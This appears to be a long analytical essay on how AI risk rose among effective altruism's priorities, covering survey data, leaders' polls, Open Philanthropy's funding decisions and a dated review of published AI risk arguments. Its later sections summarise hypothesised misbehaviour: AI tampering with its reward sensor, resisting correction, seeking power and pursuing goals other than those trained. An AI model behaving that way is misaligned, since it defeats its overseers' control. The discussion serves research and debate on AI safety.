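Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans, who had heard of effective altruism by 2013, with people who had arrived later. In 2017 the veterans split about evenly on whether AI was a top or near-top priority, and the newcomers were less keen. The veterans may have come for poverty and gradually warmed to AI, or they may always have been different. On poverty there is direct evidence of a difference between cohorts, since newcomers favoured it as a cause less than veterans did in the 2015 survey but more than veterans did in 2017.

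In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked people whether their main cause had changed since they joined, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said yes. Among the changers who described their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. The widely quoted figure that 54% of changers had moved to the long-term future is an inference. The question didn't ask what people prioritised now, so Rethink Priorities took the answer from a separate question that made everyone pick one broad area. The 57% and 54% figures also don't show that most changers moved from poverty to the long-term future, since some left poverty for animals and some came to the long-term future from climate change. Among those who had begun with poverty or animals, AI was the most common top priority by 2019, though far short of a majority.

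The same data allow a rough estimate of how much support for the long-term future came from persuasion and how much from recruitment. Of the 41% of respondents who chose it, Rethink Priorities found that 55% had changed cause since joining. Converts therefore made up about 22% of the whole sample, and people who had held the priority from the start made up about 18%. The 22% is an upper limit, because a person who moved from nuclear war to AI would count as having changed cause without having converted to anything broader. It also relies on respondents' memory of what they believed when they joined, on average over three years earlier.

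The best discussion of people who left the community is in the comments on Todd's *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, written after the 2019 wave. One reader argued that members who didn't find longtermism convincing might have stopped calling themselves effective altruists without changing how they gave or worked. Another knew many more people who had converted than people who had left. The first replied that she might look like a convert herself, though she was agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. She thought others might have felt they had to seem longtermist to keep their access to the community. A survey would either miss these people or record them as persuaded.

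David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied, citing the trend data, that many people had switched towards AI, but that it was quite possible non-longtermists had been dropping out over a longer period, before 2017. Nobody has good numbers on these departures.

### Ratings by engagement

People who are more involved in the movement rate AI higher and poverty lower, in every survey wave that allows the comparison. In 2019 respondents rated their own involvement from 1 to 5, and Todd calculated the top causes at each level. Among the roughly 450 people at level 5, 48% chose a longtermist cause and 24% a near-term one. For levels 4 and 5 combined, the figures were 43% and 33%. At level 3 the two most popular causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (almost 20%).

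Other markers of involvement show the same pattern. In 2018 the 523 respondents who belonged to the movement's online forum chose AI much more often than non-members did, and poverty much less often. In 2019 the odds that a LessWrong member would rate AI the top priority were 2.5 times those of a non-member, with other factors held constant. Respondents coached by 80,000 Hours had a 15-point higher chance of choosing the long-term future. But the models behind these results explain only 2% to 17% of the variation in people's preferences, so most of it comes from factors the surveys didn't measure.

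The engagement scale is partly circular. Its top level gives working at an aligned organisation or leading a local group as examples, and level 4 mentions attending EA Global or applying for career coaching. By 2019 many of those jobs and events involved or were connected to longtermist work, so a doctor who gave half her income to malaria charities could honestly rate herself a 3. Moss thought forum membership was a safer proxy because the forum covered at least some variety of causes.

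AI's average rating can also rise without anyone changing their mind if the share of highly engaged respondents grows. For example, if highly engaged people rate AI 4 on average and everyone else rates it 3, the overall average rises from 3.3 to 3.5 when the highly engaged group grows from 30% to 50% of the sample. Rethink Priorities has used its five-point engagement scale only since 2019, so nobody can properly correct for this in the earlier years, when AI rose from a low base.

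### What the leaders thought

Since 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism has held the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of senior people. The questions in the forum's cause polls changed from year to year.

| Poll | People surveyed | Question | Long-term future or AI | Global poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 38 | Which of four funds is most cost-effective? | 51% of votes for the Long-Term Future Fund | 12% |
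| June 2018 | 37 | Same | 64% of votes for the Long-Term Future Fund | 4% |
| July 2019 | 33 | Ideal division of the movement's resources | 54% to longtermist work, roughly 30% to AI | – |
| 2020 | – | Same | 28% to AI | 9% |

In the first two polls, leaders estimated how much money given to each of three other funds would do as much good as $1,000 given to the fund for building the community. Neither poll included a question about AI. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) reports that in the 2017 poll, the median leader valued donations to the Long-Term Future Fund as highly as donations to the community fund, and 20 times as highly as donations to the global development fund. Individual estimates varied over five orders of magnitude, and some people gave the ratio upside down.

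80,000 Hours cautioned that the question was about the next dollar to a particular fund, and that Nick Beckstead ran both of the favoured funds and had less outside money to draw on than the other two managers. A leader might think the next dollar to one of those funds unusually valuable without thinking that the whole cause deserved most of the movement's resources.

Leaders' preference for long-term work had become a little stronger by 2018, when 18 of 28 votes in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* went to the Long-Term Future Fund and 1 went to global development. By contrast, 41% of the community members who answered the 2017 EA Survey named poverty as the top priority.

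80,000 Hours offered three explanations of the gap. The forum's organisers might have tended to invite people focused on the long-term future. Leaders might have had more exposure to the arguments for longtermism than the average respondent. Or leaders might have come to believe in longtermism for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours wrote that people who see themselves as intellectual leaders have an incentive to hold views that look counterintuitive or cutting-edge, and that organisations may prefer to hire people who already agree with them. This last explanation is close to the information cascade that Lempel described. The leaders' votes would look the same whether sound arguments or a cascade had persuaded them.

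The 2020 poll came from a successor event, the EA Coordination Forum, and 80,000 Hours published only a summary. Attendees thought on average that 28% of the movement's money and labour should go to AI, about twice the 13% that Todd estimated it received. The highest version of his estimate was 17%. On average, attendees thought global poverty should get 9%, compared with an estimated actual share of 30%.

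The percentages in the 2019 poll may not accurately show what participants wanted. Aaron Gertler, who wrote up the poll for the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought most participants had chosen their percentages very quickly. A reader noticed that the average answer for wild animal welfare implied about 35 highly engaged people working on it, when the main organisation in that field employed eight, mostly part-time. Participants seem to have answered as if money and staff could move immediately.

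### The complaint about the guest list

Readers of each leaders' poll objected that the organisers had chosen people who would favour the long-term future. A respondent to the first poll made this objection in a comment under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community* (2017), doubting that the sample represented the movement's leaders.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours tested the objection in several ways. It counted one vote per organisation instead of one per person, and the conclusions hardly changed. It found that 10 respondents worked on the long-term future and 2 on poverty, but thought this proved little, since people who decide that a cause matters most tend to go and work on it. Then it wrote to 20 people who had considered themselves effective altruists before taking jobs at poverty or animal charities or at GiveWell, and 13 replied.

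Respondents who worked on animal welfare or global development gave more mixed answers than bias toward their own fields alone would predict. About 35% of their votes went to the animal fund and 18% to the global development fund, but 26% went to the community fund and 21% to the Long-Term Future Fund, so nearly half went outside their own fields. Nobody in the main sample who worked on the long-term future or movement building chose the animal or global development fund.

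80,000 Hours added these people to the main sample and reported that the long-term and community funds still came out well ahead. But the median value for the Long-Term Future Fund fell from 33 times the median for global development to 10 times, even though leaders outnumbered the dozen added respondents by more than two to one.

The 2019 argument, in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, was sharper. One critic calculated that about half of the respondents were based in London and about 30% in the Bay Area, and listed well-known organisations working on poverty or animals that seemed to be missing. The critic wrote that a result like "30% to AI" means something quite different if people who favour other causes were absent. Rethink Charity, which ran the EA Survey, said that nobody from its projects had received an invitation that year, although people from those projects had attended before.

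The organisers largely accepted the criticism. Gertler agreed that the event "did skew longtermist", but noted that three of the seven organisations the critic had named had someone on the invitation list. Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that he and two colleagues had voted on a list of names, which their own networks had probably biased. He said the centre had a history of promoting longtermism "in somewhat underhand ways", and that calling the event a leaders' forum was probably a mistake. He suggested it was more accurately described as a group of people his staff thought it useful to bring together.

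Todd accepted in his reply that the leaders differed from the average respondent, but argued that they matched the most engaged half of the community, which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 people. Leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to longtermist work, and 48% of people at engagement level 5 had a longtermist top cause. He warned that the first figure describes an ideal budget and the second counts people's top causes, but the two groups' priorities were still similar. Readers who worried about departures pointed out in reply that this similarity could have come from people agreeing with each other or from people who disagreed becoming less engaged.

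The leaders' polls are also limited as evidence because some respondents worked for the organisations that had made the grants and the rankings. Open Philanthropy staff made up 5 of the 38 respondents in 2017, 4 of 37 in 2018 and 6 of 33 in 2019, and 80,000 Hours supplied three each year. These staff were unlikely to say that AI was a low priority.

### Whether leaders moved before members

Leaders favored AI and other long-term causes more than members did whenever both were surveyed. In 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund received 51% of leaders' votes, while at most 27% of EA Survey respondents named AI or another far-future cause as the top priority. The questions differed, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

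It is much harder to say when the leaders shifted toward AI safety. The first poll of their cause preferences was in August 2017, after 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first and after the OpenAI grant. 80,000 Hours reported its impression that most of the leaders had started out focused on poverty or animals and later changed their minds, but it gave no dates. Moss's figures for forum members offer a small clue. Forum members' preferences were fairly stable between 2017 and 2019 compared with those of the full sample, and closer to the leaders'. If forum members represent the active core, then much of the core's shift had probably happened by the spring of 2017.

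In May 2014, before Open Philanthropy had made any grant for AI risk, 41% of the EA Survey's respondents supported work on it. That is a substantial minority, even allowing for the many LessWrong readers in the sample, so leaders did not introduce AI as a cause to members who were unaware of it.

In the EA Survey waves before and after Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI in 2017 and CSET in 2019, respondents rated poverty, not AI, the top cause. The largest commitments were therefore made ahead of majority opinion in the movement, which rules out the idea that the money followed a general shift in opinion among members.

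The matched respondents changed their minds between November 2015 and the spring of 2017, while the institutions were committing themselves. There was no survey in 2016, so the data can't show whether members followed 80,000 Hours or whether both were responding to the same books and conversations. No one asked respondents for their reasons either, so a person who rated AI a 5 in 2017 might have worked through the arguments or might have trusted somebody who had. Garfinkel's complaint depends on that difference.

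### The trend after 2020

AI continued to rise among the community's priorities. In the 2022 survey, which had about 3,000 respondents, AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes, and highly engaged respondents rated AI highest on average. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* reports that by 2024, around 70% of about 1,850 respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority. About as many gave global health and poverty that rating, but slightly more named AI as their top priority.

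Compared with the earlier waves, this looks more like AI catching up than poverty collapsing. The share placing AI in the top two categories rose from about 45% in 2017 to 70%, while poverty rose from 65% in 2018 to 70%, under a label that had widened to include health. Ballan also notes that ratings for most causes rose between 2015 and 2020, so some of AI's early gain may reflect more generous ratings overall. That explanation does not fit the period after 2020, since climate change, mental health, nuclear security and cause prioritisation research all fell to their lowest levels in 2024, and AI and animal welfare were the only causes that had risen steadily since they first appeared.

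The members' ideal budget was also moving towards the leaders'. In a supplementary survey from December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 members would on average have given AI 23% of the movement's resources and global health 30%. In 2020 the leaders had wanted more than that for AI and less than a third as much for global health.

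## One funder's decision traced through its own documents

The surveys didn't cover people's reasons, but Holden Karnofsky left a detailed record of his. He led Open Philanthropy, where grants needed his approval and Cari Tuna's. He started out as a critic, and he wrote about AI risk at length before, during and after the decision to fund work on it.

### A sceptic in 2012

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donors could do much good through the Singularity Institute, a charity later renamed MIRI. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on the LessWrong forum in May 2012.

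He first set out the argument he was attacking. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build a machine far more intelligent than people. It would probably maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and nobody could stop it. Most possible utility functions would be disastrous for humanity, so researchers had to work out a "Friendly" one in advance.

Karnofsky's first objection was that this plan would probably fail even if it seemed to succeed. Even if the institute proved that its design was Friendly and 100 of the world's most able people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where proofs of security often turn out to contain mistakes or to rest on a bad definition of "secure". The machine might also have the right values but a wrong picture of the world. He thought complex plans usually fail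 when nobody can test them along the way.

The second objection was that an advanced AI needn't act on its own. Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action. He addressed the reply that developers racing for power would build agents anyway, answering that developers that reckless would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either.

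This is close to the detailed criticism that Garfinkel later found scarce, although Karnofsky was no expert on AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. So Karnofsky, who would later lead the largest funder of AI safety, declined to support it in 2012 partly because its advocates had not written their case down properly.

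### The first investigation and the first grant

In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began what it called a shallow investigation, a brief look at a problem to decide whether it deserved more research. The write-up, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cites events from 2015, so the team finished it at least a year later. Staff published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. They also spoke informally many times with two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei (a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu) and Jacob Steinhardt (a doctoral student at Stanford).

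Open Philanthropy's main concern was a powerful agent that pursued a badly specified goal. It also worried that governments might use AI for war or social control, which Amodei thought might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. It listed good reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might arrive as tools before agents, and progress might be slow, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching strong players to beating everybody. Later critics attacked *Superintelligence* for assuming a sudden jump in ability, a problem Open Philanthropy had at least noticed.

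Outsiders could check less of the positive case. Open Philanthropy judged that there was no clear way to build an advanced agent without running into these problems, and that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals. In footnotes to both judgements, it said its reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and informal conversations.

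Open Philanthropy also treated one piece of evidence lopsidedly. After a conference in early 2015, many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work on robust and beneficial AI. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure they meant to endorse the worry about losing control. It reasoned that if they did, that was a reason to take the worry seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. On this reasoning, even an expert's indifference counts in favour of the cause, and only a good explicit rebuttal counts against it. Open Philanthropy looked for such rebuttals and found the ones it read largely unconvincing.

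The first grant, $1,186,000 in 2015, went to the Future of Life Institute to add to a research competition funded by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) explains that a major attraction was the chance to help choose the projects. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four won funding. Open Philanthropy decided on the grant late in the process and completed it well after the competition ended. About 8 of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed. A year and a half later, six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well.

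Garfinkel did not object to exploratory spending of this kind. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, later moved to 80,000 Hours and interviewed Garfinkel there. Lempel was the one who could not understand how he had missed the problems in *Superintelligence*, which his colleagues had recommended to readers as the most detailed argument for the risk. He was only one member of the team, and his colleagues didn't endorse everything in the book. Still, his admission is the best evidence that professional grantmakers could read the main text and miss much of what was wrong with it.

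### The case of May 2016

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. It said the cause stood out unusually strongly on its three criteria and that it would make the argument in later posts. The work would mainly take up senior staff time, so it expected to do less work on choosing other causes. It published the argument in two long posts on 6 May, only about a week after the announcement.

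The first post, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than "superintelligence" because a system that greatly sped up science could count even if it was worse than people at most other things.

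Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. Without this forecast he would probably still have funded AI safety, but he would have given it a lower priority.

He had first looked for support in surveys and trends. In the survey he considered most useful, the median date by which researchers gave a 10% chance of AI able to do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He distrusted these figures because respondents had answered off the cuff and might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He learned little about what AI would be able to do from estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power.

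Karnofsky gave much more weight to his technical advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, all friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. With three other early-career researchers, they were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not. The list didn't look especially long, and Karnofsky thought further work on deep learning might solve many of the problems. Together, the group's opinions suggested a chance of at least 10%.

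Nobody had published the list, and Karnofsky left it to the researchers whether anyone would. He ended the post by going through his argument and explaining how far an outsider could check each part:

| Part of the argument | How an outsider could check it, according to Karnofsky |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is possible in principle | Talk to experts in several fields, who would probably agree |
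| Surveys and trends are consistent with the forecast | Repeat the search, although this evidence is not enough by itself |
| A few broad breakthroughs might be sufficient | Talk to experts, who would probably accept that nobody knows |
| Deep learning has made major advances | Read a summary of recent results, with technical help |
| The remaining core problems could plausibly be solved soon | Build trusting relationships with technical advisers, or become an expert |

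The forecast depends mostly on the last row, which readers had no practical way to check. Karnofsky wrote that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he did not expect to convince people. He did say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or less confident advisers. Most forecasters offer less than that, but readers still had to take his word that the list of problems was short.

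### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied the funder's usual criteria. He argued that AI was exceptionally important because people might misuse it or lose control of it on a scale that would damage the whole world. He expected its effects to be good on balance and did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he warned that his view of accidents might change a great deal within a year.

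His argument about importance multiplies three quantities:

expected loss = chance of transformative AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives × size of the loss

Karnofsky put a number on the chance of transformative AI, but not on the chance that it would lead to catastrophe. If the first is 10% and the second is also 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1%. If the second is only 1%, the overall chance is 0.1%. He thought the stakes were high enough for the cause to stand out anyway, and either figure might be enough when the risk is to the whole of civilisation. But readers had no estimate of the chance of catastrophe to dispute until 80,000 Hours published one the following year.

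Neglectedness was the easiest part to verify. Only a few organisations worked on the risks, most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI. Musk, the only comparably large private donor Karnofsky knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky acknowledged that the well-funded AI companies might end up doing all the relevant work themselves.

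Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened that objection, as did conversations about technical problems. He gave the example of a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. A sufficiently capable system might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and tests on a less capable version might never reveal the problem. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper with more examples.

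He argued that even if the research led nowhere, grants would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. This strengthens the case for the grants but makes it hard to say what result would count as failure.

The unpublished conversations therefore affect the importance and tractability criteria, which both rely on the 20-year forecast, but not neglectedness. A reader who put the chance at 1% could still accept AI as one cause among several, but would have less reason to agree that it deserved more senior staff time than any other.

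Karnofsky had tried to test his views on people outside his circle. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in private labs. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, but most had spent little time on the question. A few prominent people whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. He became only slightly more positive as a result, which seems about right given that some of the likeliest critics were missing. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders could not read the participants' objections.

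He also listed the risk that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, and conceded that the decision left much room for debate.

Open Philanthropy had awarded at most about $1.7 million for AI safety before the two posts appeared, less than 1% of what it would award by the end of 2021. The Berkeley and MIRI grants, which made up all but about $0.5 million of its 2016 AI safety awards, came later that year.

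### What changed his mind

Karnofsky had promised to explain how his views had evolved, and he did so that September in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and found the subject fascinating. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the arguments, so he inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments he didn't know about. By 2012 he suspected that the difference between tools and agents was the missing counterargument.

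In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it attracted a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of them used his own argument about tools.

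The most influential book on AI risk therefore changed his mind mainly through its reception. He had already encountered most of its arguments without accepting them. The 2015 conference then convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no established field had real expertise on the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

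In 2012, Karnofsky took experts' silence about AI risk as a sign that they had good objections. By 2015 he took it as a sign that they hadn't thought about the problem. The later reading had better support because he had asked them. But learning that people dismiss an argument for poor reasons removes only one reason to doubt it. The argument still has to be checked on its merits, and his account does less of that. He does answer his second objection from 2012, explaining that deep learning, along with methods that train a system by rewarding its actions, had made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that it would be hard to see how such systems reached their decisions. He doesn't return to his first objection, but it was an objection to MIRI's plan more than to the risk, since the danger is greater if Friendly AI is nearly impossible to design.

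Other influences were more personal. Karnofsky had come to trust the effective altruism community's judgement, partly because its interest in AI now looked prescient. He said a conversation with MIRI's leaders had shown him that they were arguing from substantial probabilities, such as 1% or 10%, rather than from a tiny chance multiplied by enormous stakes. The transcript, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), is public. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science had also made him more open to speculative projects without quick feedback.

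This trust is worrying because Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement could each have been relying partly on the other, as in the information cascade that Lempel described. Karnofsky wrote that he would now put more weight on arguments that were getting attention from the relevant effective altruists. Members of the movement could take Open Philanthropy's interest as a sign that careful people had vetted the arguments.

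Motivated reasoning, however, is a poor explanation for the whole change. Karnofsky had criticized MIRI's case publicly and at length, and he had to give up a position his readers could quote back at him.

### Funding MIRI despite reservations

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). The funder had asked reviewers to assess five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it was making the award "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It was not convinced that MIRI's mathematical approach was worth more than other kinds of safety research, and found the technical quality hard to judge.

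Open Philanthropy's reasons for making the grant had little to do with those five papers. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving machines the right goals, its research might improve, and the grant would add to the number and variety of people in the field. To renew the grant, Open Philanthropy wanted a more compelling case for the research's relevance, or impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning programme. The grant equalled more than a quarter of MIRI's spending for the year. MIRI (2016) called it the largest it had received and planned to use it towards doubling its research team.

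Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017 at two and a half times the original yearly rate. Critics can fairly complain that it paid for research it did not find convincing. They can do so only because it published its doubts, the size of the review and the conditions for renewal alongside the grant.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had already defended grants of this kind in *Hits-based giving* (4 April 2016), which compared philanthropy to investing in start-ups, where a few huge successes make up for many failures. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who cares about expected value should be willing to make either grant and accept that most grants of the second kind will achieve nothing.

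He thought the best risky grants would often look bad to outsiders. His examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. If a funder backs only what it can justify to everybody, it will end up with causes that already have broad appeal. So he wrote that Open Philanthropy did not "expect to be able to fully justify ourselves in writing".

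The funder's staff recommended grants in internal documents, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff turned the documents into public pages. This was meant to stop grantmakers from avoiding ideas that would be hard to explain. A public page that appeared after a grant may therefore summarise reasons already written in an internal document before it.

The essay is a good defence of taking risks but a weaker defence of leaving reasons unpublished. Even if most great successes were hard to justify at the time, most ideas that are hard to justify may still be bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals would become hits, and 8 of those 10 are hard to justify in writing, as are half of the other 990. A hard-to-justify proposal then has a 1.6% chance of being a hit, four times the 0.4% chance of an easy one. But about 98% of the hard-to-justify proposals still fail, so the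 results depend heavily on how well the funder picks among them.

Karnofsky's answer was to find deeply informed people, question them closely and trust them. Nobody had measured how well this worked. He admitted that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often such grants succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

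The essay also set a standard for openness, under which readers should be able to learn each decision's main pros and cons, key premises and process, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. The posts of May 2016 meet this standard well. Karnofsky had promised that staff would always disclose relevant relationships to decision-makers. This safeguard became less visible from August 2017, when, according to a footnote, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations. That made it harder for outsiders to judge whether friendship had influenced a grant.

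The essay answers the charge of committing too early for the funder, but not for the wider movement. Tuna and Moskovitz could question Karnofsky for as long as they liked before risking their own money, while a student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate had no such chance. Karnofsky saw this difficulty for small donors. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's work was mainly for major philanthropists with time to investigate, and that its write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give other people enough reason to take it at its word. By the same reasoning, its grants were a poor basis for anyone else's career choice. Coefficient Giving still describes its approach as hits-based.

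### How other causes got in

Open Philanthropy did not take up AI risk more easily than its other new causes. Karnofsky used criminal justice reform as his example of a programme that his team had not tried to document fully. It relied on views that Chloe Cockburn, whom Open Philanthropy hired in 2015, had formed through years of conversations and relationships in the field. The funder explained her role and why it had chosen her. It recommended about $20 million for criminal justice reform in 2016, and in its review of that year Karnofsky still expected to publish "significantly more content" on the subject in the coming months. For AI, he had set out the premises at length before the funder recommended about $11 million.

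Farm animal welfare followed a similar path to criminal justice. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 and recommended $2.5 million of grants that year. Karnofsky's long-term goal was for Cockburn and Bollard to make most of the decisions in their own areas, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. Grants in criminal justice, farm animal welfare and AI all depended on the judgement of trusted people, but in the case of AI, Open Philanthropy wrote more about where that judgement came from.

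The other two causes did have rough estimates of the good done per dollar. Open Philanthropy described its early attempts at such calculations in April 2016, with examples from criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and global development policy. Both causes also produced countable results. By the end of 2016, animal welfare grantees had won cage-free pledges that would affect more than 250 million hens a year once companies carried them out. A criminal justice grantee estimated that a new Illinois law it had helped pass would cut the state's prison population by about 3,000. Karnofsky could not point to any tangible effect of the AI grants and did not expect to for a long time.

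This difference makes the unpublished part of the AI case more serious than a similar gap elsewhere. If Bollard had misjudged how companies would respond to a campaign, they would not have made the pledges, and Open Philanthropy would have found out within a year or two. If Karnofsky's advisers had misjudged the core open problems, no result in 2017 or 2018 was likely to show it. Other researchers might have caught such a mistake by reading and criticizing a list of those problems, but none was available to them in May 2016.

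## When detailed public arguments for and against AI risk appeared

In 2016, Karnofsky's advisers had not published their list of open problems, but much of the rest of the argument was already in print. *Timeline of AI safety* lists warnings from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Dating the written case from either warning would be generous, since neither gave readers much to check.

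Four grades separate the later texts by what they give a reader:

- An *argument* offers reasons why AI could be catastrophic, or defends one step of that reasoning.
- A *full case* does this at book length or premise by premise, so that opponents can see what they would have to deny.
- A *machine-learning case* fits the reasons to systems that learn from data.
- *Answered criticism* means that a critic has engaged with the reasoning in detail and a defender has replied.

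A text can receive more than one grade. The argument has up to five premises, and many texts defend only some of them. The arrival premise is that machines will match or beat people at most kinds of thinking. The speed premise is that they will then go far beyond human ability in a short time. The goals premise is that their makers will struggle to give them the intended goals. The power premise is that machines with the wrong goals will tend to gather resources and resist correction. The permanence premise is that people will be unable to recover afterwards. Newer versions of the argument usually leave out the speed premise.

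### Four early texts

Omohundro (2008) defended the power premise in *The basic AI drives*, arguing that advanced AI of any design will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers counteract the tendency. He had put the paper on his website in November 2007. Mark Waser objected in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, defended the arguments about speed and goals, and argued that people underrate what a more intelligent machine could do. He had been circulating the chapter for two years, and wrote in the August 2006 draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

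Hibbard also wrote an early criticism of the draft, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He complained that Yudkowsky had presented Hibbard's work as a technical failure by confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from reward, with one particular algorithm. The complaint was narrow and partly in self-defence, but reinforcement learning later became a standard way to train capable systems, so the early literature would have benefited from more arguments of this kind.

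The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the first text that critics could dispute premise by premise, *The Singularity* (2010). It defended claims about whether and how fast advanced AI would arrive, with separate premises for reaching human-level AI, going beyond it, and going far beyond it. Chalmers argued that AI would arrive "before long", by which he meant within centuries, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. His discussion of whether the outcome might be terrible was looser.

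In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as staying in existence. The first claim shows that a brilliant machine could in principle have a terrible goal, but it doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build one.

These four texts total 122 pages. By 2012 a diligent reader could have found some support for most of the premises, but only by piecing the case together from a conference paper, a book chapter and two philosophy articles.

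### The book of 2014 and the paper of 2016

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first book to make the full case for AI risk. It argues for the claims about speed, goals, power and permanence, and supports the claim about arrival mainly with surveys of experts. James Barrat's popular book *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI also published a short book that year. Counting either as a full case would make the date about a year earlier.

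Two of the book's first six chapters cover how fast an intelligence explosion would go and how much of a lead it would give one project. A reader who doubts sudden jumps therefore has to work out how much of the rest still applies.

In June 2016, six researchers led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper defends the goals premise for trained systems by showing how they can cause harm their designers didn't intend. Garfinkel considered it the clearest account of those engineering problems. It makes no sustained case that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a reader could accept its argument and still choose to give to malaria charities.

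*Timeline of AI safety* dates 80,000 Hours' own summary, a profile called "Risks posed by artificial intelligence", to 7 April 2016, a year before Wiblin's fuller profile.

### The texts of 2019 to 2021

Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers, published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong in March 2019. The post argues that trained systems could develop goals of their own, gain power and keep it permanently, without claiming that this would happen quickly. It is only a few pages long, and readers spent well over a year arguing about what it meant.

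*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, followed in June. It defends the goals premise with a new argument, that training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. Garfinkel said in the interview with Lempel and colleagues that he thought this argument was promising but that nobody had worked it out sufficiently.

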